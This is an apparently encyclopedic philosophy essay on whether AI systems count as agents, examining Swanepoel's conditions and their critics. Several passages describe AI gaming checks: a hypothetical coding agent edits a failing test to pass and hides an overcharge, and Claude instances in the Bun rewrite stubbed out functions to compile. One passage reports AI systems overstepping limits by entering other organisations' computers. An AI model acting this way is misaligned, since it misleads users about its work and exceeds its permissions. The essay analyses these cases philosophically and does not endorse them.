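# Whether AI Systems Are Agents: The Philosophical Arguments

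## What is an agent, and what is being asked about AI?

In philosophy, an agent is something that acts, rather than something that things merely happen to. People are agents, and many philosophers now count at least some animals too. Computer scientists use the same word for programs that take in information, choose steps and carry them out, and "AI agents" of this kind now write software and run searches with little supervision. Philosophers disagree over whether any such program acts in the sense that a person or a cat does. Danielle Swanepoel argues that AI systems do not, based on four conditions she draws from theories of human agency. Others hold that some programs are already agents, though only simple ones. The disagreement is partly about machines and partly about what acting is, which philosophers were debating well before such programs existed.

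In the best-known version of the puzzle about acting, Ludwig Wittgenstein asks what is left over if we subtract the fact that a woman's arm goes up from the fact that she raises it. On the usual reading, something must be left over, because arms also go up when nobody raises them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of a sleeper whose arm rises because someone tickles her. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, adds the example of a hand that lifts because a magnetic pulse has stimulated the brain. Wong also applies the distinction to thinking, since a person can reason her way to a solution or have it come to her while her mind wanders.

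In a looser sense of "acting", fire acts on a log. This sense is old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, the earliest recorded use of "agent" in English is in an alchemical treatise of 1471, where it meant a force capable of acting on matter. Anything that has effects is an agent in this sense, and nobody disputes that this includes AI systems.

### The standard conception and the causal theory

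Most current work in the field goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and to essays that Donald Davidson published from 1963 on. Anscombe and Davidson disagreed about much, but they shared what philosophers now call the standard conception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* sets out its two parts.

One part makes intentional action, meaning something done on purpose, more basic than action in general. Suppose a man comes home and turns on the light, which alerts a burglar in the kitchen. He turned on the light on purpose, but he didn't alert the burglar on purpose, since he had no idea anyone was there. Alerting the burglar is still something he did, because the same event was intentional under another description, "turning on the light". If a wiring fault had turned on the light instead, the burglar would still have been alerted, but not by anything the man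 did.

The other part ties acting on purpose to acting for a reason. Anscombe's test for intentional action was a special use of the question "Why?". Someone acts intentionally when she can say, from her own point of view, what her action is for, even if she didn't prepare the answer beforehand. An agent, on the standard conception of agency, is whatever can act intentionally.

That leaves open what it is to act for a reason. Davidson held that a reason is a desire for some end together with a belief that the action will serve it, and that this pair causes the action. Suppose Larry goes to Gus the barber. He wants a haircut and believes that Gus will give him one. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either pair would make sense of the trip, but if Larry in fact went for the haircut, Davidson's explanation is that the first pair caused him to go and the second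 did not. Philosophers who deny that reasons are causes need another way to explain the difference. A few have appealed to what the person would have done if one of the attractions had been missing, but the causal theory remains the most widely held view. Most of its defenders now count intentions among the causes too. Michael Bratman observed that a person can want clean teeth, believe that this takes a visit to the dentist, and still stay at home until she intends to go.

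On a simple version of the theory, an event is an intentional action if and only if a suitable belief and desire cause it. Davidson himself gave a counterexample. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would free him of both. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands go slack. His belief and desire fit what happens and cause it, but he does not let go on purpose, and his letting go is hardly an action. So the belief and desire have to cause the movement *in the right way*. Philosophers call cases like the climber's deviant causation.

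Philosophers have struggled to say what the right way is. Harry Frankfurt thought the trouble came from looking only at what precedes a movement, even though an agent guides an action while it is happening. Others look at whether the movement is sensitive to circumstances. A climber who meant to let go would have opened his hands differently if the rope had turned out to be sticky, whereas a nervous spasm would not have adjusted. Davidson doubted that anyone could complete the analysis.

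The causal theory matters for AI because it describes an agent by its organisation and doesn't require flesh or a brain. Certain mental states must cause certain movements in the right way. If a computer had beliefs, desires and intentions, and these guided its outputs, the theory would give no further ground for denying that it acts. Whether a computer has such mental states is a separate question, and most defenders of the theory think it would need real internal states with the right contents. Some critics of the standard conception find it too demanding. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues count bacteria as agents without suggesting that bacteria have beliefs.

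### The engineering definition

Computer scientists define agents differently. The best-known AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, takes the intelligent agent as its unifying theme. In the passage Wong quotes from the 2020 edition, they describe AI as the study of agents that receive percepts, or units of information, from their environment and act in it. Each agent implements a function from sequences of percepts to actions. Wooldridge's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as a computer system that can act autonomously in its environment to meet its design objectives, though he admits that his field has no agreed definition.

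A thermostat is an agent in the thin sense that it senses and responds, and Wooldridge uses it as his first example. Its sensor signals either that the room is too cold or that the temperature is OK, and two rules link these signals to turning the heating on or off. The result is slightly uncertain, since the room may stay cold with the heating on if the door is open. Wooldridge does not think a thermostat is an *intelligent* agent. An intelligent agent must also be flexible, which means responding to change in time, taking some initiative in pursuing goals, and dealing with other agents. In his view, dealing with other agents requires negotiation and cooperation as well as exchanging data. In an earlier survey, *Intelligent agents* (1995), Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings included similar properties, together with autonomy, in what they called a weak notion of agency, and they pictured such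 an agent as a kind of software process running on a computer. A thermostat does not meet this notion because it doesn't communicate with other agents.

The thermostat shows how far the engineering definition is from the standard conception. It has no evident desire for warmth and no belief about the room, and one cannot ask it Anscombe's question "Why?". Wong complains that Russell and Norvig begin from an "entirely undefended premise", that artificial systems are agents. The complaint is partly fair. Engineers may define a technical term as they please, and this one has helped them compare designs. But the definition does not support the further conclusion that the program *does* things as people do, so they would have to defend that separately.

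### Words with two meanings

People do mix up the two senses. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, Facal (2026) reported on a symposium that the Canadian research consortium IVADO held on 22 May 2026 to find out whether philosophers and AI researchers mean the same thing by "agency". His introduction says that in public and sometimes scientific discussion, speakers move between the technical and the philosophical vocabulary and end up crediting AI systems with "choices" or even "intentions". Audrey Durand, a computer scientist, told the meeting that researchers had long talked of "training" models without implying that machines learn as people do. Words like "wanting" and "deciding" are easier to take literally now that the systems are so sophisticated. Programmers have also built a family of agent designs around components called beliefs, desires and intentions, but these names do not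 settle whether the programs want anything.

Some of the disagreement at the symposium was over words. Tegan Maharaj offered technical indicators of agency, including long-term planning and direct impact on the world, and treated agency as a matter of degree. Anandi Hattiangadi denied that large language models are agents in any meaningful sense, arguing that they have no beliefs, desires or intentions. Both could be right, since a system might plan in the engineer's sense without having any psychological states. But Hattiangadi's denial is also a substantive claim about these systems, and agreeing on vocabulary would not settle whether it is true.

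"Intentional" is the most confusing term in this debate. In ordinary English it means "on purpose", but philosophers of mind also use "intentionality" for the property of being about something, as a belief is about the weather. Something can be intentional in one sense and not the other. A street map is about a city but does nothing on purpose, and a person's belief that it is raining is about the rain but isn't something she did deliberately. Still, if actions done on purpose are those that beliefs and desires cause in the right way, then whatever acts on purpose must have states that are about things. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, relies on this link when he asks whether AI systems have intentionality in order to find out whether they can act. However, a system could have many states that are about things and still do nothing on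 purpose.

"Autonomy" is ambiguous in a similar way. Wooldridge uses it to mean that a system acts without intervention from humans or other systems and controls its own internal state and behaviour. This is operational autonomy, and a thermostat in an empty house has a lot of it. The philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre told the IVADO meeting that agency requires self-directedness, by which he meant pursuing one's own ends. This is goal autonomy, which the thermostat lacks because someone else chose its temperature. A prisoner has goal autonomy but little operational autonomy, because he has his own ends but can do little to pursue them without a guard's permission. If an AI system runs for days unattended, that is evidence of operational autonomy, but it doesn't show whose goals the system was pursuing.

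Agency also differs from moral agency, which is being answerable for what one does. A cat that stalks a bird is acting, but nobody holds it responsible. Facal's introduction blurs this distinction with the claim that philosophers typically understand agents as members of moral and political communities, which describes moral agents. The standard conception requires only the capacity to act intentionally, and many philosophers accept agents that lack even that. An AI system might therefore act even if blaming it seems absurd, and showing that it acts would not show that it can bear blame.

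### Three questions

Arguments about artificial agency tend to conflate three questions that need different kinds of answer: what makes something an agent, what evidence would show that a given system is one, and when people should treat a system as an agent, whether or not it is one.

Anscombe, Davidson and Barandiaran each offer an account of what makes something an agent. Wong points out that philosophers of action have mostly concentrated on a narrower question: which of an agent's movements are actions, and which merely happen to her? They could assume that healthy adults are agents, but with infants, insects and AI systems they first have to establish whether the system can act at all.

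Wong distinguishes two ways to look for evidence of agency. A researcher can work like a physiologist, studying clear cases of agents to find out what internal organisation enables them to act, then looking for similar organisation elsewhere. Or she can work like a field biologist who meets an unknown species and can only observe its behaviour. Behaviour can mislead, since people readily describe even shapes moving about in an animated film in terms of what the shapes want and believe, as Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found in 1944. Language models make this problem worse because they learn from text that human agents wrote. Hattiangadi holds that they reproduce the patterns in that text. If so, we would expect a model to produce sentences that sound like an agent's whether or not it is one. Some philosophers would resist separating behavioural evidence of agency from agency itself in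 this way. On Daniel Dennett's approach, known as the intentional stance, it is appropriate to attribute beliefs and desires to something when doing so supports successful predictions.

How to treat an AI system is a practical question, and people often have to answer it before settling whether the system is an agent. At the IVADO meeting, the philosopher Alexis Morin-Martel set aside the metaphysics and discussed what happens to trust when people can no longer tell whether they are dealing with someone who can answer for what they say. An office might also plan its security around what a program "will try to do" without anyone believing that the program tries to do anything. The usefulness of this language is not by itself a reason to think it is literally true.

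### How a language model becomes an AI agent

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions. By itself, it takes in text and returns text. Engineers turn it into an AI agent by writing a program that sends it a task and a list of tools, such as opening a file or running a command. When the model's output names a tool and its inputs, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or the program reaches a limit. A model can take in only so much text at once, its "context window", so longer jobs also need memory, often notes that the system saves to files and reads back later.

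*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner 2026) describes such systems at work in detail. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026 he moved its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with up to 64 instances of Anthropic's model Claude running at once. He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate the usual patterns, and Claude wrote these up as a guide for the other instances. For each piece of work, one instance wrote the code, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers had separate context windows, which contained the changes but none of the writer's reasoning. Sumner tried this process on three files before starting on all 1,448. He watched the output, and when something went wrong he generally had the instructions changed and left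 the same process to repair the code.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not neutral about how well its model performed. He does list 19 faults that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. Willison (2026), a programmer, found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Anthropic's Claude Code and concluded that the new version of Bun was in everyday use.

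These systems had a good deal of operational autonomy, and Sumner had set the goal. His account also contains an example of the ambiguous vocabulary. He says he kept writers and reviewers apart because "the Claude that wrote the code wants the code to get accepted". Perhaps it does, but the two were also running on different text. The writer had a plan and a train of reasoning in favour of the code, and the reviewer had an instruction to find what was wrong with it. This might explain why they behaved differently, even if neither wanted anything. Keeping them apart is sensible on either explanation.

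### The failing tests

An episode in Sumner's account suggests a simple case for testing the arguments. He wanted every part of the new code to compile, meaning that a program could translate it into something a computer can run. Some instances got it to compile by replacing troublesome functions with empty placeholders, so those functions no longer did their job. Sumner added a rule for the reviewers, and the replacements stopped within a few hours. He says that no tests were skipped or deleted in the whole project, and that he personally checked that they were running.

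Suppose a coding agent is working for a small online shop. A test is a short piece of code that checks whether a program gives the expected result. One of the shop's tests checks that an order costs £12, but it fails because the program returns £14. The user tells the agent to make the failing test pass. The agent can repair the program, change the test to check for £14, or ask the user whether the postage charge has gone up. If it has, the program is right and the test is out of date.

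Suppose that it alters the test, and the shop goes on overcharging its customers. By the engineering definition this was an action, as the other two would have been. On the standard conception, the system acted only if the change was intentional under some description. The most likely candidate is "making the test pass", and "hiding the overcharge" might then be an unintended description of the same action, as "alerting the burglar" is of turning on the light. A causal theorist would ask whether the system had anything that amounts to a desire to pass tests and a belief that the edit would make this one pass, and whether these guided the edit. The case would be different if a fault in the surrounding program had garbled a file name and overwritten the test. Wong draws a similar contrast between an output that a system has learned to produce and one that comes from a glitch in the circuit,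 but he warns that drawing this contrast does not yet show that the system is active in any substantial way.

The user has to decide how far to trust the agent. She may lock the test files before the next run because she expects the agent to change them again. She can do this without having a view on whether changing them would count as acting.

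## Why does Swanepoel conclude that AI systems are not agents?

One could decide whether the shop's coding agent acted when it changed the test by listing what every agent must have and checking the system against the list. Swanepoel's *Does Artificial Intelligence Have Agency?* (2021) attempts this. She starts from the standard conception and asks what has to lie behind intentional action. It requires control, which a sleeper lacks over a leg that twitches. It also requires autonomy. A man who hands his wallet to a mugger at gunpoint controls his hand, but he acts against his will. Swanepoel doesn't think these are enough, since some higher animals seem to have both and she regards it as debatable whether they are agents. She wants an account that also covers the desires, beliefs and deliberation from which intentional actions come. In her view, behaviour alone would not settle whether something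 is an agent, because a person can act as if she were in love without being in love.

Swanepoel takes four well-known theories of human agency, picks out the features they share, and treats these as the minimum for being an agent. She calls the result common-ground agency.

### Four theories of human agency

Harry Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not have a first-order desire. An alcoholic may want a drink and also want not to want one. If she drinks, she does something she wants to do, but Swanepoel takes Frankfurt's view to be that her will is not free, because her second-order desire had no effect. Swanepoel also takes from him the idea that people identify with what they care about, so they gain when it does well and lose when it does badly.

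Swanepoel draws on Michael Bratman's account of planning. Even making a cup of tea involves finding a teabag and boiling the water, and she thinks an action without any planning would be spontaneous rather than intentional. Bratman's planners see themselves as having a past and a future, and try to make their means fit their ends.

Christine Korsgaard holds that people make themselves into agents by acting. She compares action to a house, whose walls and roof together provide a habitable shelter. Providing shelter is what makes something a house, so a house without a roof is a poor one. Similarly, in her view, the function of action is to constitute a unified agent, and norms of rationality, such as coherence and consistency, follow from that function.

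David Velleman objects that the standard causal story of action leaves out the agent. In that story, beliefs and desires cause a movement, and the person herself seems to have no part in it. He doesn't think Frankfurt's second-order desires help, because someone might go along with her own motives out of boredom or depression. Velleman adds a drive to make sense of what one is doing, so an agent tends to do whatever would make the most sense to her. When she surprises herself, she lacks the self-knowledge that would have explained her action.

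### The conditions and the three worlds

Swanepoel draws four conditions from these theories:

- **Reflection and deliberation.** An agent has desires, beliefs and preferences, and identifies with them as her own. She can also recognise that other agents want different things.
- **Awareness of self in time.** She understands that she existed in the past and may exist in the future, so she can learn from what she has done and plan what to do.
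- **Critical awareness of environment.** She sees objects and events as giving her options, and she understands that her actions have effects.
- **Freedom of choice.** She could have done otherwise, which Swanepoel tests by asking whether she is able to break a norm on purpose.

Swanepoel suggests that someone who lacked any one of these would not act in the way characteristic of an agent. Her example is planning a meal, which involves thinking about where to eat, what you would like, when to eat it, and whether to have the dessert you promised yourself you would skip.

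She then imagines planning this meal in three possible worlds. In the first, you know that you will not exist in an hour. In the second, you will live on, but your actions don't count as yours, as if you were playing a slot machine that paid out every time but you never received the money. The third is the ordinary world. Swanepoel argues that agency is intact only in the ordinary world, because planning a meal is incoherent if you have no future, and you have no motive to decide anything if your actions aren't yours.

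The end-of-the-world case doesn't show as much as Swanepoel needs it to. Someone who knows she has an hour left has no reason to book a table for tomorrow, but she can still ring her sister or open the good wine, and she would do either on purpose. That person also understands time perfectly well, including the fact that she has no future. The slot machine is a better case for Swanepoel, since it is hard to see why anyone would go on playing. Even here Swanepoel allows an exception if the winnings go to someone the player cares about, which suggests that the player needs a reason to act but doesn't have to benefit herself. Neither case takes away a person's awareness of her surroundings or her ability to break a norm, so they don't test whether an agent could do without those.

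### Restating the conditions for AI

Swanepoel anticipates the objection that a machine might fail her conditions merely because it is not human. She therefore rewrites them in what she calls an AI-friendly form, replacing words such as "awareness", "desires" and "understand" with terms that suit a computer. She argues that if AI systems fail even this easier test, that is compelling support for the view that they are not agents.

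The easier condition for reflection and deliberation requires a system to have goals, preferences and a network of beliefs. It must be able to compute that some goals take precedence over others and that all of these help determine its actions. Programmers can give a system a ranking of outcomes. In the designs with components called beliefs and desires, a "desire" may be just the value of a variable. Swanepoel also mentions a robot that Takeno and colleagues built in 2005, which could tell its own mirror image from another robot of the same design. She doubts that this amounts to human self-awareness, but the easier condition doesn't require that. She concludes that AI can satisfy it "with a stretch of the imagination".

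Awareness of self in time requires a system to compute its presence in the past, present and future. Swanepoel accepts that memory meets this requirement for the past. For the future, she finds only predictions based on earlier patterns, and she thinks that even neural networks that learn sequences struggle to do much more. She also says that a future should matter to an agent, and she finds it highly doubtful that it matters to an AI system. She concludes that AI barely meets this condition.

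To be aware of its environment, a system must compute inputs from its surroundings and act in accordance with them. It should also be able to weigh its options and compute that its actions have effects. Swanepoel points to programs that describe pictures, self-driving cars, and robotic vacuum cleaners that map a room, clean it and return to the dock. She says AI meets this condition on the most generous interpretation. A reviewer told her that this set the bar very low. She agreed, but replied that the low bar helps her argument, because AI fails to achieve agency even on this diluted account.

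Swanepoel argues that AI systems fail the requirement of freedom of choice. To meet it, a system must be able to break rules deliberately, and Swanepoel holds that an AI system cannot do this because it cannot act against its programming.

### Which verdicts the conclusion needs

Swanepoel thus gives AI two generous passes, one bare pass and one failure. Yet her summary refers to "the failure of meeting all four criteria", and her introduction says that AI fails to satisfy the four features. These statements fit her verdicts if she means only that AI doesn't meet the whole set, but contradict them if she means that it fails each condition. Three years later, in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, Swanepoel and Corks (2024) reported that AI falls short in "at least two" of the criteria. They name freedom of choice, which they now call "norm violation", as one of them, and the other is presumably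 awareness of self in time.

Swanepoel treats each condition as necessary, so an AI system that fails any one of them is not an agent. If she is right about freedom of choice, AI systems are not agents even if they meet every other condition. Otherwise, her conclusion depends on the condition on time, which she says they barely meet. Since barely meeting a condition is still meeting it, she would have to count this as a failure instead, as the 2024 summary seems to do.

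She could also return to the original wording. Passing the easier test doesn't show that a system passes the harder one, and perhaps AI fails all four conditions as she first stated them. Having a "desire" that is the value of a variable, for example, doesn't show that a system identifies with anything. But the easier test was meant to answer the objection that her conditions are about humans, and that objection would apply again if she gave the test up.

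Another difficulty is that Swanepoel relaxes the conditions unevenly, and AI does badly on those where she keeps psychological words or brings them back. When she restates reflection and awareness of environment, she replaces identifying and understanding with computing, and AI passes both. Her restatement of the condition on time also mentions only computing, but she then asks whether the system is "invested" in its future or identifies with it, which the restatement had left out. In restating freedom of choice, she keeps the word "deliberately". If she had treated that condition like the others, she might have asked for a system that can compute that a rule applies and produce an output that violates it, which many programs could do.

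Swanepoel might reasonably reply that some psychological words have to stay in the test, because a rule-breaking output that nobody meant is only a malfunction. But then AI fails the test because it lacks certain mental states, and she would need to show that it lacks them. She does suggest at the end that AI systems may fail because they have no phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is nothing it feels like to be one, but she offers this as a possible explanation of the failure, not as part of the test.

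### From human agency to agency in general

Even if AI systems do fail one of the conditions, that would rule them out as agents only if every agent must meet it. Swanepoel thinks every agent must, because four theories of human agency share the condition. Their agreement would be some evidence for this if the four were rival accounts of what any agent is, since philosophers who disagree about much else might all require reflection because agency really does require it. But if the theories describe an especially developed kind of agency, their agreement is evidence only about that kind. Four manuals on competitive swimming might all require the tumble turn, for example, but that wouldn't show that a child who crosses the pool without one isn't swimming.

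Frankfurt and Bratman both seem to have the more developed kind of agency in mind. In the 1971 article that Swanepoel relies on, Frankfurt asks what a *person* is. As course notes from Pomona College show, he accepts that some other species have desires and make choices, and that a few even appear to deliberate, but he thinks only humans have second-order desires. He calls animals and young children "wantons", creatures that act on their desires without any wish about which desires should move them. On his account, a wanton lacks free will but still acts.

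Frankfurt made the point more directly in "The Problem of Action" (1978). The lecture notes *Mind and Reality* set out his argument as follows. A spider's life contains a contrast between what the spider does and what merely happens to it, such as crossing the floor and being blown across it. Human life contains the same contrast. Spiders have no intentions and don't deliberate, so intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders. Since the contrast is the same in people, intention cannot explain it there either. Someone might deny that the two contrasts are the same, or insist that spiders have simple intentions. Even if one of these objections succeeds, Frankfurt, who is one of Swanepoel's four sources, still holds that some agents don't deliberate at all.

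In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), Bratman likewise distinguishes purposive agency from the fuller agency of adult humans "in a broadly modern world." He says that we are purposive agents who also reflect on our motives, plan ahead, and see ourselves as persisting through long projects. These capacities are close to Swanepoel's conditions on reflection and time, but Bratman treats them as additions to purposive agency.

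It isn't even clear that the theories share all four features. Swanepoel lists what is fundamental in each theory before comparing them, and awareness of one's past and future appears only on Bratman's list. She finds it in the others through her own inferences, which may be sound. She reasons, for instance, that the recovering addict must be thinking about her future, and that whatever makes sense to do must be something one can go on to do. Frankfurt would probably reject her test for freedom, since he describes a willing addict who takes his drug of his own free will, although he would have craved it whatever he thought about it.

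Infants and animals are a problem for the method. Swanepoel says that we are not likely to consider a two-year-old an agent, and that this is why we don't hold her accountable. But accountability is a mark of moral agency, not of agency as such. If a toddler takes a biscuit just after her father has said no, he will not blame her as he would an adult, but she took it on purpose and even seems to have deliberately violated a norm. Swanepoel also cites Cassidy and colleagues (2005), who found that three-year-olds have difficulty seeing past their own desires to those of other people. Her example is a young child who is asked to pick a present for her parents and picks something she would like herself, but that child has still chosen the present.

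Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, object that Swanepoel's account excludes most animals as well as machines, so it cannot be an account of agents in general. In their example, it can be up to a cat whether it scratches the couch or pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. We distinguish what the cat does from what happens to it without asking whether the cat identifies with its preferences.

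Swanepoel could accept that cats and toddlers are not agents, and she comes close to this when she calls the status of higher animals debatable. Most people would find that hard to accept, and it would leave her without a word for the difference between a cat jumping and a cat falling. Or she could limit her claim to the kind of agency that adult humans have. Some of her phrases suggest this, such as when she says that AI can't get a grip on agency "at least not in the way that human beings can". The limited claim is much easier to believe, but it allows that an AI system could act in the way a cat does, and many who think that some programs are agents would be satisfied with that.

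### Other ways to set a minimum

Rejecting Swanepoel's conditions doesn't show that AI systems are agents, and some of her critics set minimum conditions of their own. Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025), prefers to describe systems along several dimensions, but van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think there is a real difference between having agency and merely having some agent-like qualities. On their model, an agent's actions always depend on three things: its accessible history (what it has learned and achieved as an individual), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can interact with its surroundings), and its external environment. Those actions in turn change all three.

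This partly overlaps with Swanepoel's conditions on time and environment, but a cat can draw on its past without conceiving of itself as lasting through time. The model doesn't require life or consciousness either, but Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil still concluded that the language models of 2024 were not yet agents. They also exclude single-celled organisms, whose reactions to things like light seem to depend on their kind rather than on individual experience.

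Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, try to avoid starting from humans. They sort systems by how they process information. A Class I system has no memory and maps inputs straight to outputs. A Class II system has internal states, so its response can depend on past inputs, but its rule for responding stays fixed. In a Class III system, the system's own earlier activity changes that rule. Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though being Class III is not sufficient for agency.

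They count Swanepoel among those who define agency from the top down, and object that such definitions infer agency from outward behaviour. This is unfair to her, since she insists on the difference between seeming to act intentionally and doing so. Their proposal has an advantage over hers because engineers could measure what it describes. But like hers, it depends on judgements about particular cases. One of their reasons for requiring more than behaviour is that most people would not call a thermostat a true agent. Anyone who sets minimum conditions for agency has to start from some examples of agents and non-agents, and the problem with Swanepoel's account is that her examples of agents are all reflective adults.

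### From rule-based AI to the AI agents of 2025 and 2026

Swanepoel acknowledges that her conditions are "very human-centric" and that she mainly considers AI that follows explicit rules, with brief remarks on neural networks. She chose rule-based systems because she thought they were what most people used every day, and she allowed that her findings might not hold in fifty years. The systems people now argue about arrived within five years of her analysis and run on neural networks, so her conclusions need re-examining.

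Swanepoel's verdict on awareness of environment also applies to the shop's coding agent, and it takes less generosity than before. The agent can run the test again after an edit to see whether the edit worked, and it uses the result to decide what to do next. This is closer to Swanepoel's original condition, that an agent understands her actions as causes, than anything a robotic vacuum cleaner does. The coding agent's surroundings consist of files and whatever text its tools return, so it may have no information about the customers who are paying £14, but a human programmer might not know about them either. A sceptic could still say that a model trained on human writing can produce the right sentences about causes without understanding any of them.

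One of Swanepoel's two reasons for denying that AI systems are aware of themselves in time is out of date. She thought that an AI system's plans, if it had any, were severely limited by its programming, and that even neural networks did little more than predict. But the guide that Claude wrote for the Bun rewrite was a plan, and other instances worked from it. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, says that partial plans settle practical issues, pose problems about means, filter the possible solutions and guide action. Systems like Claude use plans for much of this. Suppose the shop's agent saves a note that reads "correct the postage calculation without touching the payment code". The note settles the aim, leaves open which file to change, rules out some repairs and guides the next step.

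It is less clear whether this amounts to computing *its own* presence over time. A new instance of the model may read notes that an earlier one left, and it could work the same way whether it treated them as its own memories or as a colleague's instructions. A system can also keep a good record of a job without representing itself as the one who did it. So AI systems have become much better at planning since 2021, but they have made much less progress on the part of the condition that concerns the self.

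Swanepoel's other ground was that the future doesn't matter to an AI system. Better planning wouldn't show that it does, since a program might keep a job going for a week without caring how it turned out. But her reason for requiring that the future matter to an agent is doubtful. She says the motive behind intentional action depends largely on the self being present in the future. Yet a dying woman who writes letters for her daughter to open at eighteen is planning carefully for a time when she knows she will not exist, and she has a strong motive because she cares about her daughter. An agent may well have to care about some outcome, but it needn't be one the agent will be there to see. Testing an AI system's awareness of time won't establish whether it cares about any outcome, because that is a question about its desires.

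## Does an AI system choose, or only carry out its design?

Swanepoel's case against artificial agency relies most on freedom of choice, which she thinks a system lacks if it cannot act against its programming. Others have argued that AI systems don't choose, based on how they settle ties between options or on the random step in how language models produce text. Opponents of all these arguments think a system can make real choices even if its machinery fixes every step in advance.

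### Following a rule and being unable to break it

Swanepoel compares two people at a red light. One could cross but decides to wait, and the other can't cross because a chain holds her to a post. Both do what the rule requires, but only the one who could have crossed is obeying it. The argument that Swanepoel builds on this in *Does Artificial Intelligence Have Agency?* (2021) runs roughly as follows:

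1. An agent can follow norms (rules or standards for how to act), which is more than behaving as they require.
2. Nothing can follow a norm unless it could also break that norm on purpose.
3. An AI system cannot break a norm on purpose, because it cannot act against its programming.
4. So an AI system is not an agent.

She makes the same point against some theories of human agency. If something had to follow rational norms to count as an action, nobody could act irrationally. People break such norms every day and are still agents, so she thinks any good theory has to allow for irrational action.

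The first premise is open to question, because Frankfurt's spider acts when it crosses the floor, yet it isn't following any norm. A year earlier, in *The possibility of deliberate norm-adherence in AI*, Swanepoel (2020) had used norm-following as a minimum for *moral* agency. That claim is easier to accept, because it's hard to see how we could blame something that can't treat a rule as a rule.

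The second premise also has a problem. Suppose the woman at the light hasn't noticed her chain and waits because the light is red. She couldn't have crossed, yet she seems to be obeying the rule as much as anyone. Frankfurt used cases of this kind to argue that a person can be responsible for something she could not have avoided. Swanepoel could reply that the woman was still able to *decide* to cross, even though the chain would have stopped her. I think this is the best version of Swanepoel's view, and it changes the test from what a system can do to what it can decide.

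The same goes for the shop's coding agent. If the user locks the test files, we can no longer take the fact that the agent doesn't edit them as evidence of obedience, though it might not have edited them even without the lock.

### Four things "programming" can mean

The third premise, that an AI system can't act against its programming, matters most to the argument. Whether it is true depends on what the programming is.

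An AI system's "programming" might mean the code that runs. A computer executes a coding agent's code exactly as written unless the hardware fails, so no system can act against its programming in this sense. But people can't act against the workings of their brain cells either, and nobody thinks that this alone stops them from breaking rules. Code also isn't a norm, because it determines what the computer does next, not what someone ought to do.

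An AI system's design might be its training objective, the score that developers used to shape the model. A trained model can behave in ways that would have scored badly, especially in situations unlike those in its training. It then departs from the objective but hardly disobeys it, because nobody gave the model the objective as a rule to follow. Similarly, natural selection favoured creatures that left many descendants, but a couple who use contraception are not disobeying an order.

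An AI system's "design" might mean the user's instruction, which is just text in the model's input. AI systems can depart from that instruction. If a user writes "don't touch the test files", the agent may still change one. In 2026, developers including OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their systems had gone beyond what they were supposed to do, in some cases entering other organisations' computers.

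Finally, it might be a social norm. Programmers aren't supposed to alter tests just to make them pass, and shops aren't supposed to overcharge. If the user says only "make the failing test pass" and the agent alters the test, it has followed the instruction literally but broken a norm of programming.

So the premise is true of the code, but the argument works only if it is also true of instructions and social norms, and that is false or at least unproven. Swanepoel was mostly discussing systems in which the code and the norm differ little, because the designer writes the norm into the code. A ticket barrier that opens only for a valid ticket can't let someone through out of kindness, and it isn't obeying the fare rules when it stays shut. She seems to be right about systems like that.

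Some computer scientists want to build AI systems that can deviate from norms. *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* starts from the idea that norms are not hard controls, and proposes that a responsible artificial agent should respect them but depart from them when blind compliance would make things worse. Swanepoel doubts that an entity programmed to accept norms could really adhere to them or violate them. But people's capacity to disobey comes from their genes and upbringing, so an AI system's capacity to disobey can't be disqualified just because it came from outside the system.

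### What would make a breach deliberate

An agent can break an instruction without meaning to. During a long job, the owner's instruction might drop out of the model's input. The agent might not recognize the file as a test file, or a fault might garble a file name. In these cases the agent has not broken the rule deliberately, just as a person who forgot, misunderstood or slipped would not have.

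To break a rule deliberately, the system would at least have to represent the rule, recognise that the edit would break it, and make the edit anyway because something counted in favour of doing so. Breaking the rule needn't be its purpose. A driver who runs a red light to get an injured child to hospital knows that she is breaking the law, but her purpose is to reach the hospital. If Swanepoel required people to break norms for the sake of breaking them, many law-abiding adults would not meet the requirement.

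The user could test part of this by running the same job many times without the instruction, with it, and with a reason added to it. If the agent leaves the test alone whenever it can find an honest repair, and alters it only after several repairs have failed, that would suggest that the instruction has some influence but that something else can outweigh it. If the agent alters the test just as often with the instruction as without it, the instruction has no detectable influence, and it would be odd to call the agent defiant.

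The agent might also write, while working, that it isn't supposed to touch the file. This would be close to a confession if a human programmer wrote it, but it is weaker evidence of a deliberate breach when it comes from a language model, which learned from human writing. Swanepoel's premise, however, is that the system *cannot* commit such a breach, and the weakness of this evidence doesn't support that claim.

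### Ties and voluntarist reasons

Swanepoel and Corks look at a different sort of choice, in which there is as much reason to do one thing as another. Their argument is:

1. When its reasons are tied, an agent can create a new reason by committing itself to some consideration, and this ability is a hallmark of agency.
2. AI systems break ties by logic, mathematics, arbitrary rules or chance, and none of these creates a reason.
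3. So AI systems lack a hallmark of agency.

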